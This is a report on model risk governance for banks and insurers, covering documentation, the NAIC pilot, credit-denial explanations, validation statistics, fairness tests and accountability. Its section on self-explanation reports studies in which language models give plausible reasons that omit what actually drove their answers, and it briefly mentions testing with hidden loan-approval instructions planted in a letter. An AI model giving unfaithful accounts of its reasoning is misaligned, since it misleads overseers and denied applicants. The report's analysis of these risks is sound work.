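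If a bank ranks each use separately, no single row of the table shows that a flaw in the shared language model could affect memos, complaints and loans on the same day. The American agencies advise banks to assess risk in aggregate as well, including the risk from several models relying on the same data or methods. This matters more for general-purpose models than it did for credit scores, and a bank should probably have a separate entry for the shared model, rated at least as high as its riskiest use.

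### What the developer must write down

Under the 2011 American guidance, documentation should let a person unfamiliar with the model understand how it works, where it fails and what it assumes. The agencies' 2026 section on documentation is two sentences long and mentions continuity of operations, the tracking of recommendations and exceptions, and help with repairs.

OSFI gives developers fuller instructions. Developers should describe how to set up and run the model, its assumptions and method, the data and how to maintain it, the limits on use, and the tests they performed. They should also record which experts contributed judgement and how it affected the output. For example, if a manager at the invented lender had raised every default forecast by half because a recession looked likely, nobody could have reconstructed the forecasts from the formula alone.

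A bank that uses a language model can document its prompts, the model version, the material the system retrieves and its own test results. It usually cannot describe the training data, because the supplier holds those details. The developer's published system card covers the model in general but none of the bank's uses.

The EU AI Act makes documentation a legal duty for high-risk systems. Before a credit-scoring system goes into service, its provider must compile a technical file. The file covers the system's intended purpose, main design choices, training data origins, human oversight arrangements, test results, accuracy for the groups it will be used on, foreseeable harms and monitoring plans. A lender that builds its own system counts as the provider. The provider must update the file as the system changes and keep it for ten years. A bank can store it with the records financial law already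 requires. The file is meant for officials checking compliance, whereas model risk documentation mainly helps the firm's own staff.

Securities firms must also keep records of what they told their clients. American brokers must preserve business communications, including those an AI system wrote, for at least three years. A chatbot with 50,000 conversations a day would generate about 18 million records a year.

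Those records show what the client read, but not how the system produced it. To investigate a bad recommendation, the firm would also need the prompt, the client data the system retrieved and the model version in use that day. FINRA's oversight report for 2026 suggested that firms consider logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version was in use. Even with complete logs, a firm may be unable to reproduce a particular answer, because many language models choose their words partly at random.

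### The NAIC's test of a common questionnaire

American insurance regulators have spent 2026 testing a standard way to collect these records. Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began piloting the AI Systems Evaluation Tool in March. It is a set of questions for examiners, and insurers do not pass or fail it. *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the working group in charge has since renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose.

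The questions come in four exhibits. In Exhibit A, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses in each part of its business, and how many models directly affect consumers or have a material financial impact. Exhibit B covers governance, including how the insurer judges whether a system's actions are reversible. In Exhibit C, the insurer describes each high-risk model, including its version, limitations, test methods, latest test date and any enforcement action over its use. Exhibit D lists 25 categories of data, from aerial imagery to voice analysis, and the insurer gives its source for each. Examiners can stop after Exhibit A if the answers suggest little risk.

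Insurers initially decide which of their models are high-risk. When commenters asked for a definition, the NAIC (2025) replied that the company's own assessments would drive the evaluation at that stage, and that regulators would request information to evaluate how the company made those assessments. This saves examiners from reading thousands of entries, but the models an insurer ranks too low are the least likely to reach Exhibit C unless an examiner samples the inventory for them.

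The August 31 draft describes generalized linear models, which insurers have long used to set prices, as a machine learning technique and gives them their own columns in Exhibit A. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported the broader scope on September 17. Logistic regression is a generalized linear model, so American insurance examiners may treat it as machine learning, although the European Commission has suggested it is not AI. The American choice seems sounder for this purpose, since insurers can overcharge drivers with old formulas as easily as with new ones.

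So far the pilot has shown more about the questionnaire than about the insurers. By June at least one state had reached Exhibit C, while others had not sent their first questions. States found that the terms "AI program" and "governance program" confused people and that "materiality" needed a tighter definition. The August draft lets the regulator set a materiality threshold or has the insurer disclose its own. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of the changes, also lists among the additions a direct request for a model inventory, which earlier drafts had only implied, and a question about how the insurer ensures that its models are explainable. Neither the June nor the August update gave the number of insurers with adequate records.

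Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, asked Imsirovic whether written AI procedures were becoming standard. Imsirovic answered that he had learned most of what he knew from conversations and had not seen much documentation. The answer he heard most consistently about governance was that a human is in the loop. AM Best does not gather such data systematically, so this is one analyst's impression, but it suggests why examiners want page numbers.

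In a December 2025 letter, insurers' trade groups objected that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, and that companies could apparently face penalties for what it turned up, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. The second objection has some force, because a company that expects to be penalized for what it discloses has a reason to leave systems out of its inventory. The working group planned to revise the text twice more and consider it for adoption at the NAIC's autumn meeting.

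### Reasons owed to customers

Supervisors read inventories and technical files in private, but a customer who has been turned down wants to know why, and in many places has a right to be told.

An American lender that turns down a loan application generally has 30 days to notify the applicant, and must either give its reasons or explain how to obtain them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must state the specific principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. This duty still applied in 2026. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, proposed narrowing the regulation's discrimination provisions but did not propose changing the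 notice requirement.

European law gives customers a right to an explanation of how an automated system reached its result. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian customer, whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check, was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be.

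The AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. A revised consumer credit directive lets borrowers request an explanation of an automated credit assessment and ask the lender to review the assessment. Member states were due to apply the directive from November 20, 2026.

These rights are difficult to reconcile with complex models. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and colleagues examined the problem in *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, a BIS body that helps supervisors. They found that existing techniques for explaining these models have serious limits, including unstable results. They suggested that supervisors could accept less explainability in exchange for better performance if the firm manages the risk with other safeguards. That tradeoff is reasonable for a fraud alarm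 that staff will investigate anyway. But a borrower who is refused a loan has not agreed to it, and Regulation B has no exception for accurate models that nobody can explain.

### Can a language model explain its own decision?

A lender can prompt a language model to explain its recommendation, but the explanation is another output of the model and need not describe what produced the recommendation. It will still be fluent and specific, such as "monthly debt payments are too high for the applicant's income", and look just like a proper notice.

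Researchers have found models giving false accounts of this kind. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael, Perez and colleagues showed models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that left out the pattern. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but a lender would have to show that they do so on its own loan files.

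The lender can test the model's stated reason by experiment. Suppose the model refuses an applicant who earns $3,000 a month and pays $1,500 of it towards debts, and gives the debts as the reason. The lender changes the debt payments in the file to $500, leaves everything else the same, and runs the model on it 100 times. The model still refuses 93 times. The lender then restores the original payments and removes a six-month gap in employment, and the refusals drop to 12. The gap evidently mattered far more than the debts, so a notice that gave the debts as the reason would have been wrong.

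The experiment comes close to what the European court had in mind, since it measures how different data would have changed the result. It supports an American notice less directly, because several facts may matter only in combination and a lender can't test every combination. It has to use the same model version that made the decision. Still, its results do not depend on the model's own explanation of the decision. That explanation can help a lender choose what to test, but it should not satisfy either duty on its own.

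A more cautious lender could use the language model only to extract the income, debts and employment dates from the documents, then pass them to a conventional scoring formula. The lender can calculate which factors lowered the score and put those in the notice. It gives up any other relevant information the model might have found in the file, and it still has to check that the model copied the figures correctly. But checking a figure against a payslip is much easier than finding out why a language model's output led to a refusal.

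## How models are validated, and how far this works for general-purpose models

American bank regulators divide model validation into three parts: conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design; outcomes analysis, which compares its outputs with later events; and ongoing monitoring, which tracks its performance for as long as the bank uses it. Changing one fact in a loan file and running the model again is a small piece of this work. A bank can attempt all three parts on a language model, but the evidence is usually much weaker than for a credit score or a forecast of trading losses.

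### The three parts

To judge conceptual soundness, a reviewer examines the model's method, assumptions and data, and the developer's tests. A reviewer could have challenged the invented lender's reliance on good years before any borrower defaulted. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept in SR 26-2 that examining a model's theory is not always the best approach, and suggest that measures of interpretability or a comparison with another model may be more practical for some models. A credit score built from thousands of decision trees, for instance, has no theory of borrowing to examine.

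Outcomes analysis has to separate a faulty model from bad luck. The invented lender forecast 200 defaults in the recession and got 600. If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, chance alone would typically move the total by about 14, so luck can't explain an extra 400. (Borrowers in a recession do not default independently, but that is something the developer should have allowed for.)

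After approving a model, the bank continues to monitor for changes in its products, customers, data and markets that could make the model inaccurate. SR 26-2 lets the bank decide how often to do this. It also allows the bank to use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent. In that case, the agencies suggest telling the people who rely on the model about its limitations and adding controls, such as a cap on its use.

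Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects more in the 2023 text of SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*. Every model should have an independent review, whose depth depends on the model's tier. Developers should test a model on actual observations from a variety of economic conditions, so data from eight good years is not enough. They should also run plausible future scenarios to find the limits within which the model performs acceptably. The PRA adds what it calls process verification, which confirms that the code and data feeds match the approved design. SR 26-2 barely mentions this check. A sound formula will still give wrong answers if a programmer enters monthly income in a field meant for annual income.

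In Canada, OSFI lists events that should prompt a new review, including a change to the model, a significant change in its data and a breach of its performance limits. An institution may still approve a model with known weaknesses if it has compensating controls or if the people responsible for the model justify its use. The second option is lenient, because those people include the business unit that wants the model.

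Singapore's draft guidelines of November 2025 called for testing in proportion to risk, independent review before deployment and monitoring afterwards, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists such controls in the part of the final guidelines that takes effect last, in October 2028.

### Trading losses, where validation works

Banks can test value-at-risk models unusually well. These models estimate a loss that a trading portfolio should exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at 99 percent is $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or 2.5 days in a 250-day trading year. The bank makes a forecast every day and learns the next day whether the loss exceeded it.

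Comparing these forecasts with actual results is called backtesting. Since 1996 the Basel Committee has sorted the results into three zones by the number of exceptions, meaning days on which the loss was larger than the forecast. If the model is correct and the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*),

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or about 8 percent. Adding up the chances for each zone gives the third column of the table. The fourth column repeats the sum for a faulty model whose losses exceed the forecast on 2 percent of days, twice as often as they should.

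| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Chance for a correct model | Chance for the faulty model | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 1.50 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 2.00 |

The multiplier scales the capital that the bank must hold against trading losses. The values here come from the current Basel standard, but some countries still use an older scale that runs from 3 to 4. In the red zone, supervisors presume that the model is at fault because, as the table shows, a correct model would land there about once in 4,000 years. The yellow zone is ambiguous, so the bank can try to show that it was unlucky.

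Even this test leaves the faulty model in the green zone 44 percent of the time, so a year of results in that zone is poor evidence that a model is right. The test also ignores the timing and size of exceptions. Four in one week count the same as four spread over the year, and a $200 million loss counts the same as an $11 million one.

Still, few models are this easy to check. The forecast is a number, the outcome is known within a day, and a year of trading produces 250 new cases at no cost. The penalty also rises automatically, so the bank has a reason to fix the model before its supervisor has to argue for changes.

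### Measuring drift before the outcomes arrive

A lender cannot wait two years for each set of defaults, so it also checks whether its applicants still resemble the people in its original data. A common measure is the population stability index. To calculate it, the analyst divides applicants into bands, multiplies the change in each band's share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, and adds up the results.

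| Monthly income | Share in original data | Share this month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $3,000 | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(0.35 ÷ 0.20) = 0.084 |
| $3,000 to $6,000 | 50% | 45% | −0.05 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.50) = 0.005 |
| Over $6,000 | 30% | 20% | −0.10 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.30) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.130 |

Analysts usually treat an index below 0.1 as little change and one above 0.25 as a major shift. The 0.13 in this example falls between the two cut-offs and would justify a closer look. The cut-offs are rules of thumb, and the value of the index depends partly on how the analyst draws the bands.

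For the invented lender, the index would have stayed near zero while defaults tripled, because its recession borrowers looked the same on paper as the earlier ones. The relationship between borrowers' finances and their chance of default had changed. To catch that early, the lender would need to track an early outcome, such as the share of new borrowers who miss a payment in their first three months.

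### Testing insurance for unfair discrimination

Insurance regulators have added a test for fairness, because an insurer's prices can be unfair even when its totals are accurate. Colorado's regulation requires the insurers it covers to document how they test for unfair discrimination, what they find and what they do about it. In a separate 2023 draft for life insurers, Colorado officials proposed that insurers estimate each applicant's race from name and address, and investigate further if approval rates differed between racial groups by at least five percentage points and the difference was statistically significant.

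In a July 2024 circular letter, New York's Department of Financial Services set out steps for insurers to test their use of AI or outside consumer data for discrimination. An insurer first checks whether that use has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If it finds one, it searches for a less discriminatory method that would still meet its business needs. The letter lists several measures an insurer could use, including the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by another's.

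Suppose the bank's insurance arm uses a credit score to price car policies, and tests whether its prices differ by national origin. It offers its cheapest rate to 1,200 of 2,000 applicants born in the United States (60 percent) and to 210 of 500 born abroad (42 percent). Dividing the second percentage by the first gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.70. New York sets no threshold for this ratio, but analysts often use the one in American employment guidelines, which treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact.

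The insurer now has to explain the gap. If accident records show that immigrants with low credit scores drive as safely as other customers, the insurer has no good reason to use the score. Even if the score helps predict accidents, the insurer should try alternatives. Suppose a model based on driving records predicts claims equally well, and gives the cheapest rate to 57 percent of American-born applicants and 50 percent of the others. The ratio rises to 0.88, and the insurer has little excuse for keeping the credit score.

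The ratio can hide a large gap when most people get the good outcome. If an insurer accepts 98 percent of one group and 95 percent of another, the ratio is 0.97, which is close to equal, but the second group is refused two and a half times as often. The ratio also can't measure how much more one group pays. The insurer would have to compare average premiums for that. Many insurers don't record their customers' race and have to estimate it, and errors in those estimates tend to make real differences look smaller.

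### Machine learning already strains the method

Validation becomes harder even with AI models simpler than language models. On October 20 and 22, 2025, the PRA held two roundtables with 21 firms about using AI and machine learning under SS1/23. The published slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (PRA, 2025), set out the regulator's concerns about these models in general but do not record the firms' replies.

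Several concerns were about testing. Developers commonly build a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. But both parts come from the same sample, so the test can't reveal that the sample is unrepresentative. If the invented lender had held back a fifth of its loans from the good years for testing, its model could have passed easily, and the lender would have learned nothing about how it performs in a recession. The PRA also warned that firms often test models on clean, well-organised data, then use them in noisy, changeable or even hostile conditions.

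The regulator was especially critical of the tools that firms use to explain machine learning models. These tools estimate how much each input, such as income or debt, contributes to a prediction, but they assume that the inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true. PRA researchers tried four such techniques on four types of model, using data for which they knew the inputs' true order of importance. The technique ranked the most important input first in only 5 of the 16 combinations. In three, it ranked the 35th or 36th most important input second. A reviewer who relied on one of these tools to judge conceptual soundness could approve a model for the wrong reasons.

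The PRA also said that six months between monitoring checks may be too long for a model that recalibrates itself, and that firms' policies mostly lacked numerical limits on the interval. It suggested measurable triggers for a new validation, approved fallback models and, in extreme cases, an off switch. It found that firms had recorded some AI models as low in complexity, although their own policies set a minimum rating of medium. The lower rating would reduce the scrutiny those models received. The PRA also suggested using an older technique where machine learning performs only slightly better.

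### A language model in the same process

When a bank uses one language model for memos, complaint summaries and loan recommendations, a reviewer has little to examine when judging the model's conceptual soundness, because the supplier keeps the training data and much of the method private. Even with full access, nobody could derive a loan recommendation from the model's theory the way they could from a formula.

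The reviewer can still examine the instructions in the prompt, the documents the system retrieves, and the bank's decision to use a language model for this job at all. The bank can also run its old credit formula on the same applications and study the cases where its results differ from the language model's. The American agencies suggest this sort of comparison for conventional models whose theory is hard to assess.

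Outcomes analysis works for only part of the loan tool. The bank will eventually learn which approved borrowers defaulted, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Credit formulas have the same problem, and lenders have long had to estimate the missing results. The complaint summaries are harder to check, because no later event shows whether a summary was right. Two experienced employees could summarise the same complaint differently and both do it well.

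The bank can get around this by turning quality into a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the summary includes the central fact, whether it states what the customer wants, and whether it contains anything that is not in the complaint. Reviewers can then count errors, though they will miss any fault the list doesn't cover.

Repeating a test may not give the same result. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five language models on financial tasks, such as writing database queries and answering questions about company filings, across 480 runs, 16 for each combination of model, task and settings. With the randomness setting at zero, two small models produced identical outputs every time, while the largest was consistent in only 12.5 percent of runs (margin of error 3.5 to 36 percent). Answers can differ in wording and still be correct, and a model can give the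 same wrong answer every time. But inconsistency makes it harder for an independent party to replicate a system's results. Singapore's draft treated such replication as an aim of good documentation, according to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*.

Small changes in the input cause similar problems. A language model may respond differently to "pays $1,500 a month towards debts" and "has monthly debts of $1,500", whereas a credit formula gives the same score however an applicant describes the debt, as long as the clerk enters the right figure.

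In its circular on language models, Hong Kong's securities regulator expects firms that use them for high-risk purposes such as investment advice to test whether varying the prompt changes the output. It also expects them to validate and monitor the model, have a person check the facts before an answer reaches the user, and tell clients that they are dealing with AI. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has suggested testing generative AI for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, then monitoring its prompts and outputs. Neither regulator sets a passing score. The Hong Kong fact check suits a research report that an analyst will read anyway, but applying it to a chatbot with 50,000 conversations a day would remove most of the benefit of using one.

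### How many tests are enough?

If the bank tests the loan tool on 300 past applications and finds no errors, the result supports only a modest claim about the tool's error rate.

If the tool's true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an error rate of 1 percent, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 tests is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. If the bank runs 300 tests and sees no errors, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. More generally, *n* tests without an error support a 95 percent upper limit of about 3 ÷ *n*.

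With 50,000 applications a year, an error rate of 1 percent would mean 500 mistakes. To show that the rate is no more than 1 in 10,000, or five mistakes a year, the bank would need about 30,000 tests without an error. At ten minutes each, checking the results would take 5,000 hours, which is more than two years of full-time work for one person. A single error would raise the requirement to about 47,000 tests. The bank might have to start again when the supplier changes the model.

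The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the applications the tool will process, and that the checkers notice every error. Thirty applications, each reworded ten times, do not count as 300 independent tests. A good overall result also gives little assurance about small groups. If only 15 of the 300 applications came from self-employed people with foreign documents, finding no errors among them supports an upper limit of about 18 percent on the error rate for that group.

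Any model that must almost never fail has this problem, even a conventional one. But a validator who knows a conventional model's formula can work out how it behaves between the tested cases. If a higher income always raises the score, for example, the validator need not test every income. Validators have no such guarantee for a language model, so the bank has to rely much more on counting failures in tests.

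Testers can find problems faster by choosing difficult cases, such as contradictory payslips or a letter containing hidden instructions to approve the loan. This is worth doing, but 20 failures in 100 such cases can't be used to estimate how often the model will fail in ordinary use.

### What banks and researchers do instead

The most sensible response is to validate each use separately. Singapore's financial industry has gone furthest in writing down how to do this. In March 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a toolkit developed by a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital markets firms and others, which includes case studies from the firms. The same month, the country's banking association published a handbook on generative AI, which the law firm Rajah & Tann has summarised. The handbook works through two uses: extracting and summarising information from documents, and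 writing code.

Those tasks differ in how easily a bank can check them. If a model extracts an income figure from a payslip, the answer is right or wrong, and ordinary outcomes analysis works. Programmers can run code against tests, though the tests may miss errors. Summaries need human judgement. A bank that tests the language model only as a whole would average results across these tasks and learn little about any one of them.

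Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models, take less work because somebody else has already written them. They can help a bank choose a supplier, but they do not test the bank's own prompts, documents or customers. Many also have technical weaknesses. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often can't tell whether a small lead is real. Developers may also have trained their models on the published questions, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization.

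A bank can have a second language model grade the first model's 30,000 results instead of paying people to check them, but both models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so buying the grader from another supplier gives less protection than a bank might expect.

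An imperfect grader also weakens the sampling result. Suppose the grader catches 80 percent of errors and approves all 300 outputs. The bank can say that fewer than 1 percent of outputs contain an error the grader would catch, so the true error rate could be as high as 1.25 percent. If the grader catches only half of the errors, the limit is 2 percent. The bank can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors, for instance by deleting the central fact from 200 good summaries. But the model's own errors may be subtler than the planted ones, which would make the estimate too high. People should still check a random sample of the outputs the grader approved.

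### Are the existing methods enough?

Some American officials and many firms think that the existing approach needs only modest additions. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the November bulletin announcing its framework for examiners, covers banks' use of AI in normal business. The framework includes sections on testing, performance monitoring and "extensions" to model risk management. According to Morrison Foerster, it supplements existing practice rather than creating a separate regime, and examiners should not treat AI as a distinct category of risk. Harker likewise argued in a September opinion piece, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), that examiners already have tools they can use.

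The Asian industry group ASIFMA (2026) made a narrower version of the argument in its response to Singapore's draft. It accepted stricter oversight for client-facing or high-impact AI, but argued that firms could manage low-risk internal uses within their existing arrangements. This is right about the memo tool, which doesn't need 30,000 tests because employees will read the emails it drafts before sending them.

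For the loan tool, the three parts of validation still cover the right subjects, but they may not produce enough evidence to justify the bank's intended use. Under the older guidance, the PRA expects firms to consider restricting a model, or prohibiting it for specific purposes, when validation reveals serious weaknesses. That favours the more cautious arrangement, in which the language model only extracts figures and a conventional formula scores them, because the bank can validate both steps.

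So the existing methods can be enough if banks are willing to give up uses they cannot test adequately. Adequacy is harder to define, and American, British and Canadian guidance all leave performance thresholds largely to the bank. A bank that accepts an error rate of 1 in 100 can finish its checks in little more than a week of one person's time, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take years.

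## Who is accountable for a model

Someone at a bank has to decide whether one wrong loan recommendation in 100 is acceptable, and someone has to be accountable if that decision turns out badly. Most large financial firms divide the work among three groups that check one another. Some regulators also want a named executive to be accountable for the whole arrangement.

### The three lines of defence

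The first line of defence is the business unit that owns and uses the model, which at the invented lender is the lending department. The second line is the risk function, which usually includes the people who validate models. The third line is internal audit. Auditors check that the other two groups did their jobs, but they don't repeat the validation. They report to the board.

The PRA's SS1/23 divides the first line's duties further. A model's owner is responsible for monitoring it, putting it in the right tier and getting it validated. Its users are responsible for using it only for its intended purpose, and its developers for testing it to the firm's standards. The users were at fault when the lender's insurance arm priced car policies with a loan score. The developers were at fault for relying on eight good years, and the validators should have caught that mistake.

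The second line depends on effective challenge, which SR 26-2, from the Federal Reserve and the other American agencies, still bases on skill, independence and standing. A validator who understands credit formulas but has never tested a language model lacks the skill, and one whose bonus depends on the launch date lacks the independence. Standing is the hardest to see from outside, because a validator without it can write an excellent report that the lending department ignores. An examiner could ask how many models the validators have blocked or changed in the past two years. If the answer is none out of 200, either the models were all very good or the bank ignores its validators.

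The American agencies have become less strict about how banks keep model validation independent. In 2011 they linked independence to pay and to separation between the people who build a model and those who challenge it. SR 26-2 still mentions conflicts of interest between the two groups, but says that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank is organised. This helps small banks with few modellers, but it also gives examiners weaker grounds to object when a large bank's validators report to the head of lending.

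Three lines of defence can also leave nobody responsible. After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the system had given banks a misplaced sense of security, because it blurred responsibilities and because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the business. Senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The commission recommended assigning responsibilities to named people.

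### Naming the person

Britain's senior managers regime began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they must prove that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had first put the burden of proof on the manager, but moved it to regulators in 2016.

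SS1/23 applies this regime to models. A bank should give a senior manager overall responsibility for its model risk framework, including independent validation, effective challenge, adequate staffing and prompt repairs. Firms told the PRA during its consultation that the chief risk officer was the most likely choice, but that the duties seemed to mix the first line's work with the second's. The PRA replied in *PS6/23* (2023) that the role adds to other managers' duties without replacing them. The senior manager can delegate tasks but remains accountable for the framework. The arrangement is awkward when the chief risk officer holds the role, because that person runs the function that challenges models and is also accountable for whether the whole framework works. Internal audit then has to supply most of the independent criticism of the chief risk officer.

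The PRA expects a bank's board to approve thresholds for model performance and tolerance for errors, and to challenge the outputs of the most material models. Firms called these duties unrealistic. The PRA answered that a board may work through committees and needs only a general understanding of model risk, but is ultimately responsible, even for models the bank buys.

Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, has required licensed firms since 2017 to appoint a "manager-in-charge" for each of eight core functions, such as risk management, information technology and each key line of business. It can fine a manager guilty of misconduct up to HK$10 million or three times the profit made or loss avoided, whichever is greater. None of the eight functions is specific to AI, so when a broker's chatbot gives bad advice, the heads of the business line, risk and technology could each be partly responsible,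 and each could blame the other two.

Singapore relies more on the collective duties of boards and senior management. MAS's 2025 draft AI guidelines make them responsible for overseeing AI risk. Under separate guidelines, in force since 2021, financial institutions should identify the senior managers who run their core functions and specify what each is responsible for.

Under the bulletin from the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), an insurer's written AI programme should make senior managers responsible for AI, and those managers should answer to the board or one of its committees. The insurer chooses the managers, and the bulletin creates no personal liability for them.

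FINRA's supervision rule for American brokers, Rule 3110, is more personal but applies to people lower in the firm. A broker must have written procedures, put a qualified supervisor in charge of each type of business, and assign a supervisor to every registered employee. FINRA can discipline supervisors who fail in these duties. A chatbot is not a registered employee, so presumably its only supervisor is the one in charge of the business that uses it. That supervisor may know nothing about testing software, even if they know the business well.

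SR 26-2 is the loosest of these texts. It recommends "clear roles and responsibilities" and says that sound practice includes identifying the individuals responsible for key activities. But its governance section doesn't mention the board or senior management, both of which had duties under SR 11-7, and internal audit appears only "in cases where" it is part of a bank's model risk management. A large American bank will still have all three lines because of other rules and its own established practices, but the guidance doesn't make any executive responsible for preventing a failure of the loan tool.

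### Penalties for people and firms

Regulators have punished individuals over models, though usually for how they handled the model rather than for its errors. In August 2018 four firms in the Transamerica group agreed to pay $97.6 million to settle SEC charges over funds they had sold as driven by quantitative models. The SEC found that an inexperienced junior analyst had built the models alone, that they contained many errors, and that the firms stopped using them without telling investors. Two former executives of the group's investment manager also settled, with the global chief investment officer paying $65,000 and the director of new initiatives paying $25,000.

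Regulators punish concealing a model error more heavily than making one. In 2009 Barr Rosenberg, co-founder of the investment manager AXA Rosenberg, learned that a coding error had disabled part of the risk controls in the firm's main investment model. According to the SEC, he told colleagues to keep quiet and delayed the repair. The error cost clients $217 million. In 2011 the firm repaid them and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry.

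The closest British case concerns a computer migration rather than a model. TSB, a retail bank, moved its customers to a new system in 2018 and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its main supplier properly. TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines.

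These executives could have prevented or limited the harm with ordinary diligence, such as fixing the code or having someone senior check the analyst's work. None of the cases required a regulator to decide how well a manager must understand a system that experts can't fully explain.

### Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

Many firms rely on a human in the loop, as Imsirovic heard from insurers. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, doubt that this is enough. In May 2026 they suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more, according to Alexander's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026).

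Experiments support this doubt. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with suggested ratings, which the radiologists were told came from an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced readers fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. All were specialists doing work they had trained for, though in a test with no patients waiting for results.

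An experiment published in 2025 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre used a setting closer to finance. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

People do not always defer, however. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied child welfare staff in an American county where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff were more likely to override the recommendation when the score was wrong. Unlike a loan officer who sees only the model's summary, they had their own information about each family.

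Officers who review the bank's loan tool will be tempted to defer to it. Suppose the tool recommends refusing 10,000 applicants a year and is wrong about 400 of them, or 4 percent. An officer who checks 50 refusals a day will see about two mistakes a day. An officer who agrees every time will finish early and be right 96 percent of the time. The bank can check its override records for this habit. If officers overturn only 50 refusals a year, they have caught at most an eighth of the errors.

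Checking all 10,000 refusals at five minutes each takes about 830 hours. If the officers catch a quarter of the errors, they correct 100 wrongful refusals. In the same time, they could check 1,250 randomly chosen refusals for 40 minutes each. Even if they found every error in that sample, they would correct only about 50, but the bank would know the tool's error rate to within about one percentage point and could examine those cases for a cause. If it then halved the error rate, 200 fewer applicants would be wrongly refused each year.

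This is the best argument for putting overall accountability first. The sample is useful only if a named executive has to act on it. It also does nothing for the other 350 people the tool wrongly refused that year, so applicants still need a way to ask for a proper review.

European courts already consider how much a human reviewer relies on a model's output. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German agency's credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it, even though the lender made the final choice. The EU AI Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output.

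### "Reasonable steps" for a model nobody can explain

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA for guidance that would cover how much senior managers need to understand the AI systems they oversee, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). Some in the industry argued that holding managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand is unduly burdensome. The FCA maintained that expecting some understanding is reasonable, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026).

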